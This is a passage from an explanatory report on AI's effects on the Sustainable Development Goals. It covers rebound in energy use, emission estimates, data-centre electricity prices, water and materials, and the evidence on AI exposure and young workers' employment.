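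The increase would also be uneven across states. Texas, with its heavy industry and freight, would account for 0.43 Q of it and New York for 0.04 Q. He and colleagues do not estimate emissions, but they point out that several of the states with the largest increases rely heavily on fossil fuels, which would make the increase worse for Goal 13.

### Why the direction is uncertain

The main weakness of the estimate is that nobody has measured rebound from AI in these sectors. He and colleagues acknowledge this and take their values from studies of other technologies, such as more efficient factories, cars and ride-hailing. Energy use in industry and transport rises in more than 99% of their draws, but this percentage reflects the ranges they chose and is not the probability that energy use will rise. By their calculation, a sector's energy use rises once its demand multiplier passes about 0.8.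 The range for commercial buildings lies entirely below that number and the ranges for industry and transport lie entirely above it, so the choice of ranges largely determined whether each sector's energy use rose or fell.

The borrowed values may also be too high. The central figure of 55% for tasks that AI takes over matches a figure from Saunders's study of rebound in American manufacturing. He and colleagues acknowledge that such studies usually report rebound as a share of the expected saving, but their model uses the 55% as growth in activity and doubles it for industry. Industry's 51% growth in activity amounts to a rebound of about 230%. With a rebound of 55%, industry's exposed energy use would fall by about 8%, or 0.4 Q.

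He and colleagues also ran a stricter version that converts the borrowed percentages, and the total was still +1.08 Q. With this conversion, the bracket in the formula becomes η(R − 1), which is positive only when R is above 100%. A positive total therefore still requires backfire in industry or transport. The demand multiplier helps produce that backfire, since doubling a rebound of 55% gives 110%.

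There is good reason to expect more rebound from AI than from older technologies, because AI saves labour as well as energy. In an invented example, drivers' wages are 40% of a haulier's costs and fuel is 25%. If AI saves a tenth of the fuel, costs fall by 2.5%. If prices fall by as much, and customers send 1% more freight for each 1% off the price, fuel use falls by about 8% (0.9 × 1.025 ≈ 0.92). If AI also takes over half the driving, costs fall by 22.5%, freight grows by the same percentage, and fuel use rises by about 10%. The rebound is then about 200% of the original fuel saving, although customers respond to prices as before. A study of fuel-efficient engines would miss this effect. He and colleagues may therefore be right about the direction for freight, although their estimate of the size is close to a guess.

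### Savings and growth worldwide

The IEA estimates savings and growth in energy use separately. It says known AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035 if they spread through whole sectors. That is about 3% of the energy that households, firms and vehicles use today, or roughly Indonesia's annual demand. Industry could account for 8 EJ of the savings. In buildings, AI could save about 300 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 1.1 EJ, according to an article by IEA staff in the Italian journal RiEnergia.

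These figures are scaled up from individual successes, which companies are more likely to publish than failures. In an IEA survey, energy firms named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using more AI. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart, which limits the data available for training. In many countries, regulators let utilities earn a set return on what they spend on equipment, so a new power line can be more profitable than software that makes the line unnecessary.

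The 13.5 EJ saving also excludes rebound, which explains how the IEA can expect AI to save energy in industry while He and colleagues expect it to increase energy use in American industry. If the older estimates of economy-wide rebound applied to AI, a rebound of 38% would reduce the saving to about 8 EJ, and a rebound of 87% would reduce it to less than 2 EJ.

For growth, the IEA worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The modelling had four steps:

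1. OECD economists began with experiments on how much faster people complete tasks with AI.
2. They combined these results with each country's mix of industries and readiness for AI to estimate productivity gains by sector.
3. They put the gains into a model of many countries that trade with each other, so that a country with little AI of its own can still benefit from cheaper imports. In the central scenario, *AI meets trade* (2026) reports 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points of extra growth a year in real income per person.
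4. The IEA took the OECD's figures for total output, 1.3% to 3.8% above the baseline in 2035, and used its own model of each major economy to estimate the extra energy demand.

The result is 0.9% to 2.6% more energy demand in 2035, or 6 to 19 EJ. The lower figure is similar to the United Kingdom's current demand and the upper one to Japan's. The IEA's summary instead gives a range of 1% to 4%, which may be the rounded range for output, included by mistake. Only the narrower range fits the figures in exajoules.

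Each extra 1% of output brings only about 0.7% more energy demand. AI raises output mostly in services and in rich countries, where higher incomes add little to energy use. Under today's policies, energy demand in rich countries is falling, and at the upper end of the range AI-driven growth would stop the fall. In poorer countries, demand would grow by 16% by 2035 instead of 13%, with the extra output mostly in China and India. Worldwide, energy use per dollar of output would be 0.4% to 1.2% lower than without the AI boost, so progress on target 7.3 would look slightly better even as total energy use rose.

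The IEA warns against combining its estimates of 13.5 EJ of savings, 6 to 19 EJ of growth and the demand from data centres into a net figure, because they differ too much in scope and reliability. It based the data-centre projections on equipment shipments and construction projects, the savings on case studies, and the growth figures on assumptions about the whole economy. Of the three, only data-centre demand is included in the IEA's main scenarios.

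The estimates of energy savings and of growth in energy use also rest on different assumptions. The savings require firms to adopt AI widely, while the lower growth figure reflects a smaller economic boost, so the two may not be able to occur together. The estimates may also overlap, because a factory that saves energy becomes more productive, and some of the extra growth may result from those savings. Richer firms may in turn replace old machines sooner, which saves more energy. The percentages also refer to different totals. The 3% saving is a share of about 450 EJ of energy delivered to users, while the growth percentages imply a total of around 700 EJ, which includes the energy lost in power stations.

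### Emission cuts from cleaner products

AI could reduce emissions by more than its energy savings alone would if it helps clean products replace polluting ones. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) examines power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together produce nearly half of global emissions. It estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 (London School of Economics, *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*). *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (World Economic Forum, 2025) compares this cut with the 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year that data centres could add.

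New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly once they are cheap and familiar, then slowly again as the market fills up. Stern and colleagues based their curves on the history of similar technologies, then estimated how far AI could speed up adoption by making clean products more affordable, attractive or accessible. AI might find proteins that improve the taste of meat substitutes, or cheaper materials for car batteries. Better weather forecasts could let electricity grids use more wind and solar power, and software could make more people willing to share cars.

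New battery materials face the same delays as new medicines, and people who like beef would still need persuading to switch to a better meat substitute. The estimate describes what AI could achieve if governments and companies directed it at these uses, and Stern and colleagues themselves argue that markets alone won't do so.

Shared cars are the weakest part of Stern and colleagues' analysis, which leaves out rebound. Cheaper shared rides can attract people who would otherwise have taken a bus. Schaller's study of Uber and Lyft, cited by He and colleagues, found that ride-hailing increased vehicle miles by 50% to 150%. Omitting rebound matters less in the power sector, because if cheap solar electricity leads people to use more of it, the extra electricity causes few emissions.

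In the least favourable combination of Stern and colleagues' figures, AI cuts 3.2 billion tonnes and data centres add 1.6 billion, so rebound would cancel the benefit if it offset half of the savings. In the most favourable combination, it would have to offset 93%. The figures exclude possible cuts in the other half of global emissions, and the World Economic Forum article says the true benefit is probably much larger. That may be true, but the figures also exclude harms that should be counted, including AI's use in industries with high emissions.

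### Cheaper oil, gas and seabed minerals

Oil and gas companies use AI to simulate reservoirs and run wells remotely. Kunkel and colleagues cite an estimate from a 2017 IEA report that AI and other digital technology can cut the cost of finding and producing oil and gas by 10% to 20%. Because of its age, the estimate is weak evidence about today's AI. They also cite a study which found that in 2022 the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy.

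When AI lowers the cost of producing oil, world consumption rises by less than the amount of new oil that becomes profitable. Suppose AI makes another 2 million barrels a day profitable at the current price. The price falls, buyers use more, and some other producers cut back because their wells are no longer profitable. If supply and demand respond equally strongly to the price, consumption rises by 1 million barrels a day and other producers cut output by the same amount. If demand responds only half as strongly as supply, consumption rises by about 0.7 million barrels a day. Large exporters could also hold back output to keep the price up.

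Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* (2026) describes an attempt to measure the overall effect. Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees, estimate that AI in oil and gas increases emissions by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes through output that would not otherwise happen. They run a campaign group on this subject, so how they decided which output was extra deserves close scrutiny. If AI added 1.8 billion tonnes in 2035, it would turn the least favourable result from Stern and colleagues, a net cut of 1.6 billion tonnes, into a small increase. An extra 0.47 billion tonnes would still leave a net cut of about 1.1 billion.

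Energi Media's *A trillion more barrels of oil* covers a claim that an AI tool could unlock a trillion barrels, and a critic's calculation that burning them would release about 430 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The critic doubts that the software could do it. Even if the claim were true, most of that oil could not affect emissions by 2030, because a trillion barrels is about 27 years of consumption at 100 million barrels a day.

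Kunkel and colleagues point to promises that AI will make deep-sea deposits cheaper to find and exploit. Mining them could damage habitats that Goal 14 is meant to protect, but the metals could be used in batteries that help with Goals 7 and 13. Kunkel and colleagues do not estimate either effect.

Governments can reduce the extra emissions that cheaper extraction leads to. A carbon tax can offset the fall in price, and a limit on drilling or mining can keep output down even as extraction gets cheaper. Kunkel and colleagues favour carbon pricing but consider current prices too low, and they want technology companies to report the emissions their customers cause by using AI. The IEA finds that energy policy and energy technology affect future demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

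## Effects of data centres on power supply, water and materials

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That was about 1.7% of world demand, which Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives as 28,200 TWh. Only part of the data centres' use is due to AI, because they also handle email, films and bank records.

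In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, with consumption in AI-focused data centres tripling. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raised the total slightly, to about 1,000 TWh (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). This projection comes from the Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*), which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that every pledge will be met (Evans, 2026, *IEA*).

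The gap between the two projections is small compared with the uncertainty about how people will use AI. The IEA estimates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year, but making videos or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. A shortage of the memory used in AI chips also limits growth, and the IEA expects it to last until at least the end of 2027.

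Down To Earth reports that global electricity demand will reach 33,600 TWh in 2030, so data centres would account for 9% to 10% of the growth. But their load is heavily concentrated in some places. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office.

### Emissions from electricity and hardware

The IEA projected in April that emissions from data centres would double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, some 2% of emissions from electricity generation. A year earlier, IEA (2025) slides had shown that they could reach 500 million tonnes. The November outlook projects a 70% rise by 2030. Starting from the 175 million tonnes implied by the April projection, emissions would reach roughly 300 million tonnes in 2030, which is consistent with 350 million in 2035. Data centres' electricity use would double by 2030, so each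 unit of electricity would cause about 15% less carbon dioxide than today.

These totals are lower than some other estimates. The World Economic Forum's range for 2035 starts at 0.4 billion tonnes, which is above the IEA's total for that year. The least favourable comparison with AI's possible emission cuts used the top of that range, so it assumes much dirtier or much larger data centres than the IEA expects.

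A data centre's emissions depend heavily on its location. According to Kitson, natural gas is expected to supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States by 2030, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70% in the European Union. These shares can be a poor guide to the emissions added by a new data centre, which depend on which power plant increases its output to supply it. In a region that gets most of its power from wind, a new data centre may still cause a gas plant to run longer on a calm evening.

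The IEA's figures cover electricity use but not emissions from making the hardware. *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) adds these using life-cycle assessment, which counts emissions from both manufacturing and use. Earlier estimates treated the emissions from making a server as fixed, but this paper lets them change with the hardware. Manufacturing emissions make up a considerable part of the total. The "dramatic" overall rise in emissions is based on scenarios that the AI industry promotes, so it depends on whether companies build as much as those scenarios assume.

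Vanderbauwhede also describes an indirect effect that can begin before a data centre opens. Electricity companies expect strong demand from AI, so they keep old fossil-fuel plants open and plan new ones. They then want to sell all the power those plants can produce. It is plausible that expected demand affects decisions about plants, since power companies have to plan years ahead. The argument about selling all the power is weaker, because a coal plant that stays open still sells little when wind and solar are cheaper. If AI demand is lower than expected, some of these plants will stand idle, and customers may still have to pay for them.

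### How a new data centre changes other people's bills

In many wholesale electricity markets, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone. Suppose a region needs 10,000 megawatts (MW), and the last plant required charges $40 per megawatt-hour. A data centre adds 500 MW, and the next available plant charges $70. The data centre pays $35,000 for that hour, but the other customers together pay an extra $300,000. If there had been another 500 MW available at $40, they would have paid nothing extra. (These numbers and those in the table below are invented.)

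Higher electricity prices encourage companies to build new power plants, which can bring prices down again. But a data centre can be ready sooner than the power plants and lines it needs, so its neighbours may pay more in the meantime.

Data centres can also lower bills by sharing network costs. Most of the cost of power lines stays the same however much electricity flows through them, so a new customer can reduce everyone else's share. The IEA compares this to an established air route, where reliably high passenger numbers allow lower fares. The table shows a network that recovers its costs through an equal charge on each kilowatt-hour (kWh).

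| Situation | Yearly network cost | Electricity sold | Charge per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100 million | 5 TWh | 2.00 cents |
| It uses spare capacity | $100 million | 6 TWh | 1.67 cents |
| It needs new lines | $140 million | 6 TWh | 2.33 cents |
| It needs new lines but uses half the expected power | $140 million | 5.5 TWh | 2.55 cents |

At the old charge of 2 cents per kWh, the data centre would pay $20 million a year for its 1 TWh. Other customers gain if the extra lines cost less than that a year and lose if they cost more.

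The risk in the last row is real because, according to the IEA, companies fill data centres with servers gradually and often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first. Estadão's *Data centers devem elevar emissões de carbono em 70% até 2030* puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts. Running all of it constantly would take about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year, roughly twice what data centres actually use. Grid companies have to prepare for peak demand, but a charge per kilowatt-hour brings in money only for the electricity customers use.

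Regulators can protect households by making data centres pay for the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. They can also offer faster connections to operators that agree to cut their demand when power is scarce. In the wholesale example above, a data centre that switched to batteries for the most expensive hours would keep the price at $40. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, but expects the batteries to help the grid only if operators have a reason to use them that way.

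### What prices have done so far

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared electricity prices across US states between 2019 and 2024. States where demand grew faster did not generally have larger increases in retail prices, and they tended to have lower average prices. This fits the second row of the table, in which more customers share the cost of an existing network.

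The comparison is only weak evidence about the present boom. Companies prefer to build data centres where power is cheap and plentiful, so cheap power may have caused the growth in demand. State averages can hide higher bills in one utility's area, and retail prices often don't reflect changes in costs until a regulator approves a change. Most importantly, much of the increase in AI demand came after 2024, when many grids had less spare capacity.

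Tight supply can raise the price of capacity, which is a power company's commitment to have its plants available in a future year. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC, buys capacity at auction, separately from electricity. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $270 for the following year. In the next two auctions it reached a cap, at $329 and then $333.

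The first jump in the capacity price adds about $176 a year to the bill of a household that draws 2 kilowatts at the busiest hour, if the supplier passes on the whole increase. The household may pay this before some of the data centres are built, because PJM buys capacity to meet forecast demand.

PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the first of the expensive auctions without data centres' demand, and the total cost fell from about $14.7 billion to $5.4 billion. This is better evidence than a comparison of states because it changes only one cause, but it probably overstates the long-run effect. Without data centres, years of lower prices would have led some owners to close plants that in fact stayed open. Plant closures and a stricter method of rating plants' reliability also contributed to the high price.

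Both sets of evidence can be right. Spare capacity can absorb new demand for years with little effect on prices, and then a modest addition can raise them sharply. The effect of data centres has become harder to isolate in 2026, because the war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of generating electricity in many regions, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

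### Competition for turbines, grid connections and clean power

A data centre can affect people on a different grid by competing for the same equipment. The IEA reports that orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. If a factory that makes 50 turbines a year had been receiving 50 orders, a 70% increase would bring 85. Each year at that level would add 35 turbines, or more than eight months' work, to the queue. Data centres account for only some of the new orders, but everyone in the queue waits longer. If manufacturers expand their factories, the same demand may eventually make turbines easier to buy.

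Some American developers plan to generate power on site because grid connections take so long, although this can require more equipment than a connection would. The IEA calculates that a developer has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses, so that the data centre keeps running when a turbine fails or demand swings. A 100 MW data centre therefore needs 130 to 170 MW of gas generation. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such on-site capacity by 2030.

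By August 2026, companies had proposed about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to US data centres, Estadão reports, close to the European Union's entire gas-fired capacity. The figure includes off-site plants, and many of the proposed plants will probably never be built. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could require 50 GW, 5 GW more than current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Running constantly, they would use 438 TWh a year, nearly as much as the growth the IEA projected in April for the whole world. Even projects that are never built can delay grid connections for housing estates or wind farms behind them in the queue.

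Technology companies also buy clean power through long-term contracts known as power purchase agreements. A promise to buy a solar farm's output at a set price helps the developer borrow money. The technology sector signed about 40% of all corporate agreements for renewable power in 2025. The IEA says data-centre companies' agreements now cover an amount of power equal to almost half of the sector's electricity use.

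Whether such a contract reduces emissions depends on what would have happened without it. If the solar farm would not have been built otherwise, the contract adds clean electricity. If another buyer was ready to sign, the data centre takes the solar power and the other buyer has to find another supply. A contract that matches a data centre's use over a whole year can also leave it relying on gas at night. Nuclear power could supply electricity around the clock, and planned purchases from small modular reactors rose from about 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW a year later. But the first of these reactors should start only around 2030, too late to contribute much to the goals.

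### Affordable power in poorer countries

The projected growth in data centres' electricity use by 2030 is large compared with the basic needs of people without electricity. Supplying 100 kWh a year to each of these 655 million people would take about 65 TWh, a seventh of the growth projected in April. With 100 kWh per person, each family could run a few lights and a fan and charge their phones.

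This does not mean that data centres are taking those people's electricity. Power used in Virginia cannot be sent to a village in Chad, which lacks lines, a local power source and a utility that can afford to serve it. Data centres can affect target 7.1, on access to affordable energy, mainly through the things that countries do trade or share:

- **Equipment.** A utility that needs a turbine or transformer may have to wait longer or pay more. Solar panels and batteries can help, so the delay matters most for large power stations and the main grid.
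- **Fuel.** The United States exports liquefied gas. If its data centres burn more gas at home, importers such as Bangladesh and Pakistan may face higher prices, especially while the Middle East conflict restricts supply.
- **Money.** Lenders may prefer a data centre with a wealthy customer to a rural network whose customers can pay very little.

The first two effects should be strongest when supply is short. Their size is unclear, and the 2026 energy shock probably affects the price of imported gas far more than they do.

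A data centre built in a poorer country could add to households' power supply or compete with them for existing supply. In a country with a peak demand of 2 GW and frequent power cuts, a 100 MW data centre would raise the peak by 5%. If its owner pays for a 150 MW plant and sells the surplus to the grid, households gain 50 MW of supply. If the data centre connects without adding any generation, and its contract guarantees uninterrupted power, the cuts get worse for everyone else.

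The official indicator for target 7.1 might not show this difference. It measures the share of people with access to electricity, so a family that loses power for two more hours a day still counts as connected.

### Local limits on water

The debate about AI's resource use has concentrated on energy, but in June 2026 a United Nations warning extended it to the other natural resources that AI consumes and to who bears the burden. Hale (2026), in *'Some places carry the costs and other places capture the benefits'*, summarises the complaint as AI stripping the Earth of resources while the rich get richer. How AI's profits are shared is a separate matter, but the burden of its water use falls unevenly.

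Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Many data centres remove this heat by evaporating water, which takes about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. A 100 MW data centre cooled entirely this way would evaporate around 3.5 million litres a day, about the amount 23,000 people use at home at 150 litres each. Actual use is often lower, because operators can cool with outside air in mild weather.

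If all the world's data centres had removed all their heat by evaporating water in 2025, they would have evaporated about 0.7 cubic kilometres. People withdraw roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, mostly for farming, so even this extreme case amounts to about 0.02% of withdrawals. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

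The harm from a data centre's water use depends on the source and the season. A data centre that takes treated waste water in a rainy region may harm nobody, while one that draws on a shrinking aquifer during a drought can leave farmers or households short of water. Demand for cooling is highest in hot weather, when others need more water too. As with power lines, a town may have to build new pipes and treatment works to supply a data centre, and its residents could pay part of the cost.

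Data centre operators can use less water by circulating it in sealed pipes and cooling it with fans or refrigeration. This generally takes more electricity, and if the electricity comes from a coal, gas or nuclear plant, that plant may evaporate water somewhere else. A data centre can therefore report lower water use while increasing water use in another river basin.

The two indicators for SDG target 6.4 are poorly suited to detecting local water shortages near data centres. The first divides the value of economic output by the water used. Data centres earn a lot of money per litre, so they can improve this indicator even as nearby wells run dry. The second compares water use with the available supply, but a national figure averages dry basins with wet ones.

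### Minerals and discarded equipment

Data centres need copper for wiring and minerals such as gallium for power electronics. Extra demand for copper can make new mines profitable, and these mines may destroy habitats protected under Goal 15. But producers obtain gallium mainly as a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so they can often recover more without a new mine.

If data centres push up the price of copper, they also raise the cost of other technologies that the goals depend on, such as solar farms, electric cars and rural power lines. Mining countries may gain jobs and export income from the higher price, while people living beside a mine bear the pollution. Supply can also be fragile. The IEA notes that some components depend on a small number of producers, notably in China, and that governments have restricted trade in the minerals needed for advanced power electronics.

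Fast technical progress gives companies a reason to replace equipment early. The power used by an AI server rack of a given size rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. An older building may lack the wiring and cooling for the new racks, so a company that replaces its servers may also have to replace much of the equipment around them.

Estadão reports that companies will add 120 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. If each AI rack draws 100 kW and weighs 2 tonnes, the AI capacity would need 900,000 racks weighing 1.8 million tonnes. As a rough estimate, replacing them every five years would produce 360,000 tonnes of discarded equipment a year, not counting batteries and cooling systems.

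The world threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, and less than a quarter was recorded as properly collected and recycled, according to the UN's *Global E-waste Monitor*. The AI racks would add about 0.6% to that total, much of it after 2030. Because large companies own the racks, they should be easier to collect than old phones, which are spread across millions of homes.

The effects of retired servers depend more on what happens to them than on how much they weigh. Selling them to a university or a smaller company can delay the manufacture of new ones. If they go to informal recyclers who burn cables to recover the copper, the recyclers' families breathe the smoke and toxic metals can enter the soil. Keeping a server for longer can also waste electricity, because a newer one may do the same work with much less. Longer use is more likely to reduce total emissions where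 the power is clean. On a coal-heavy grid, early replacement can be better for the climate even though it creates more waste.

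## Jobs, wages and the quality of work

Data centres need few workers once they are running, but the AI services they supply could change the jobs of about a quarter of the world's workers. Most of these changes matter for Goal 8, which calls for "full and productive employment and decent work for all" (UN DESA, *World Social Report 2026*). Target 8.5 covers employment and equal pay, 8.6 covers young people who neither work nor study, and 8.8 covers labour rights and safety. Jobs also affect women's economic opportunities (target 5.5) and inequality within countries, through the incomes of the poorest 40% (target 10.1) and the labour share of GDP (an indicator for target 10.4).

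### How AI changes the demand for workers

Economists often describe a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, checks accounts and advises clients. In the task model, which owes much to the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, AI changes the demand for bookkeepers in four steps:

1. AI takes over some tasks, such as entering invoices. Economists call this displacement.
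2. It speeds up other tasks that bookkeepers still do, so each of them produces more.
3. Costs fall, and competition passes some of the saving on to customers, who may buy more.
4. New tasks appear, such as checking the AI's output.

Displacement and faster work reduce the hours needed for each set of accounts, while lower prices and new tasks add hours. As with the furniture maker, whether total hours rise or fall depends mostly on how customers respond to the lower price.

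In an invented example, a set of accounts takes 10 hours to prepare at $30 an hour, plus $100 of other costs, and sells for $400. AI eliminates three hours of data entry and one hour of checking, but someone now spends an hour reviewing its output. The accounts then take 7 hours, and the total cost, including $10 for software, falls to $320. If customers get the whole saving, the price drops by 20%. The table shows the effects in a town whose bookkeepers used to spend 10,000 hours a year preparing 1,000 sets of accounts.

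| Elasticity of demand | Sets of accounts | Hours of work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 7,700 | −23% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 8,400 | −16% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 9,800 | −2% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 11,200 | +12% |

Hours return to their old level only if demand grows by 43%, which requires an elasticity of about 2.1. Few businesses would buy more bookkeeping if it became cheaper, so bookkeeping probably belongs near the top of the table. Translation may be further down, since cost keeps people from having many texts translated.

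The table also leaves out the rest of the economy. A shopkeeper who saves $80 on bookkeeping might spend it in a restaurant, which then needs more staff. Total employment can therefore stay steady while bookkeeping shrinks, but a 55-year-old bookkeeper who loses work may not have the skills for the new restaurant jobs.

Wages depend on which tasks AI automates. If it automates the easy ones, the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people can do it, and pay may rise even as jobs disappear. If it automates the difficult ones, more people can do the job and pay may fall. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* cites a study of taxi drivers in which AI navigation narrowed the productivity gap between skilled and less skilled drivers by 14%. The narrower gap makes skilled drivers easier to replace.

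There is good evidence that AI speeds up work. In trials the World Bank lists, customer-service agents produced 15% more with AI and office workers finished simple writing tasks in 40% less time. The highest figure, 88% for programmers, deserves less weight because it comes from a survey of how productive they felt. But a trial with a few hundred people cannot show how customers would respond if a whole industry cut its prices, so it provides little evidence about jobs.

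### Which jobs are exposed

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, publishes an index of how exposed each occupation is to AI. To build the current edition, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (*Generative AI and jobs*, 2025) started from 29,753 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of the tasks, and experts reviewed the answers. The researchers then used the results to develop an AI assistant that scored the tasks in the international classification of occupations from 0 (impossible for AI) to 1 (entirely possible).

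ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* sorts exposed occupations into four "gradients", based on each occupation's average score and how much the scores vary between tasks. Gradient 4 occupations have high scores for nearly all tasks, while gradient 1 occupations have a low average but a few highly exposed tasks. The variation matters because if every task scores 0.8, the whole job is at risk, but if half the tasks score 0.9 and half score 0.1, a person still has to do the low-scoring half.

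About one worker in four has a job in one of the four gradients, and 3.3% are in gradient 4. Women are about twice as likely as men to be in gradient 4 (4.7% against 2.4%), and the gap is wider in high-income countries (9.6% against 3.5%). Clerical jobs have the highest scores.

In March 2026, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, applied the index to employment in 135 countries. They treat gradients 3 and 4 as jobs that AI might automate, which make up about 8% of employment, and gradients 1 and 2 as jobs in which it would more likely assist the worker, which make up 17%. For a smaller group of countries with detailed surveys, they also estimate the share of women and men in the jobs that AI might automate:

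| Countries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 17% | 11% |
| Upper-middle-income | 10% | 6% |
| Low-income | Under 3% | Under 3% |

Estimates of total exposure vary even within the same organisation. The 2025 index gives 34% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, whereas *Disruption without Dividend?* gives about 32% and 15%. The ILO's gender brief, also from 2026, gives 41% and 11%. The brief covers 84 countries, according to the summary *ILO Report*, so differences in coverage probably explain part of the gap. In all three, exposure rises with income, but a change of a few points between editions does not measure AI's progress.

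Women's higher exposure comes mainly from the jobs they hold. Women do most secretarial, reception and payroll work, while men do most construction work. In the ILO's brief, 16% of female-dominated occupations are in the highest exposure categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones. These are percentages of occupations, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. The OECD finds roughly equal exposure for men and women. Its measure probably covers more than text and image generators, and other kinds of AI affect more of the technical jobs that men tend to hold.

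Exposure to AI could help women if it made them more productive and employers rewarded them for it. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, give reasons to doubt that this will happen automatically. Women use generative AI less than men, and others judge them less competent when they do use it. Unpaid care also leaves them less time to learn. *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the UN wants governments to pay for continuous retraining. However, an evening course is of little use to a mother without childcare. Progress on target 5.4, on unpaid care, may therefore affect how much women gain from AI under target 5.5.

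Measuring AI's effect on jobs requires employment and pay records, because an exposure index cannot show whether any of this has happened. The World Bank warns that exposure is not the same as use, and that the scores involve judgement, describe today's tasks and miss the new jobs AI creates.

### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

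Total employment shows little sign of an effect from AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, it rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and base pay has hardly diverged between exposed and other occupations.

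The gap has opened because firms have hired fewer young people. Departures don't explain it, since they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to Anthropic's Claude. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work, young people's employment has been flat or rising, although newer usage data make this result less clear. The pattern fits the task model, because beginners often do routine work that AI can take over, while experienced staff rely more on knowledge that nobody has written down.

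The 19% is the gap between employment in AI-exposed occupations and employment in the comparison group, not the share of jobs that AI destroyed. A graduate who takes a warehouse job instead of becoming an analyst widens this gap twice, because exposed employment falls and the comparison group grows. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and two of their checks weaken the case that it did. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, it shrinks from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. It is hard to know whether the adjusted figures are more accurate. The adjustment may remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling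 during the pandemic, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, because exposed jobs mostly require a degree.

The other weakness is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the American Community Survey shows a difference of −2.2 points (95% confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1), compared with −13.2 points in the ADP data. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

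The timing gives some support to the view that AI is a cause. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and young workers' employment in them rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It then fell by 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release, and the fall continued after interest rates had stopped rising. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the result. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody can say how much.

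The official indicator for target 8.6 may not capture a decline in entry-level hiring. It counts people aged 15 to 24 who are not in work, education or training, so it leaves out a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café. If firms hire few beginners, they could run short of experienced staff years later.

### Danish workplaces and later studies

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, find that AI has had almost no effect on pay or hours. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountancy, software development and teaching. They matched each worker's answers to official records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

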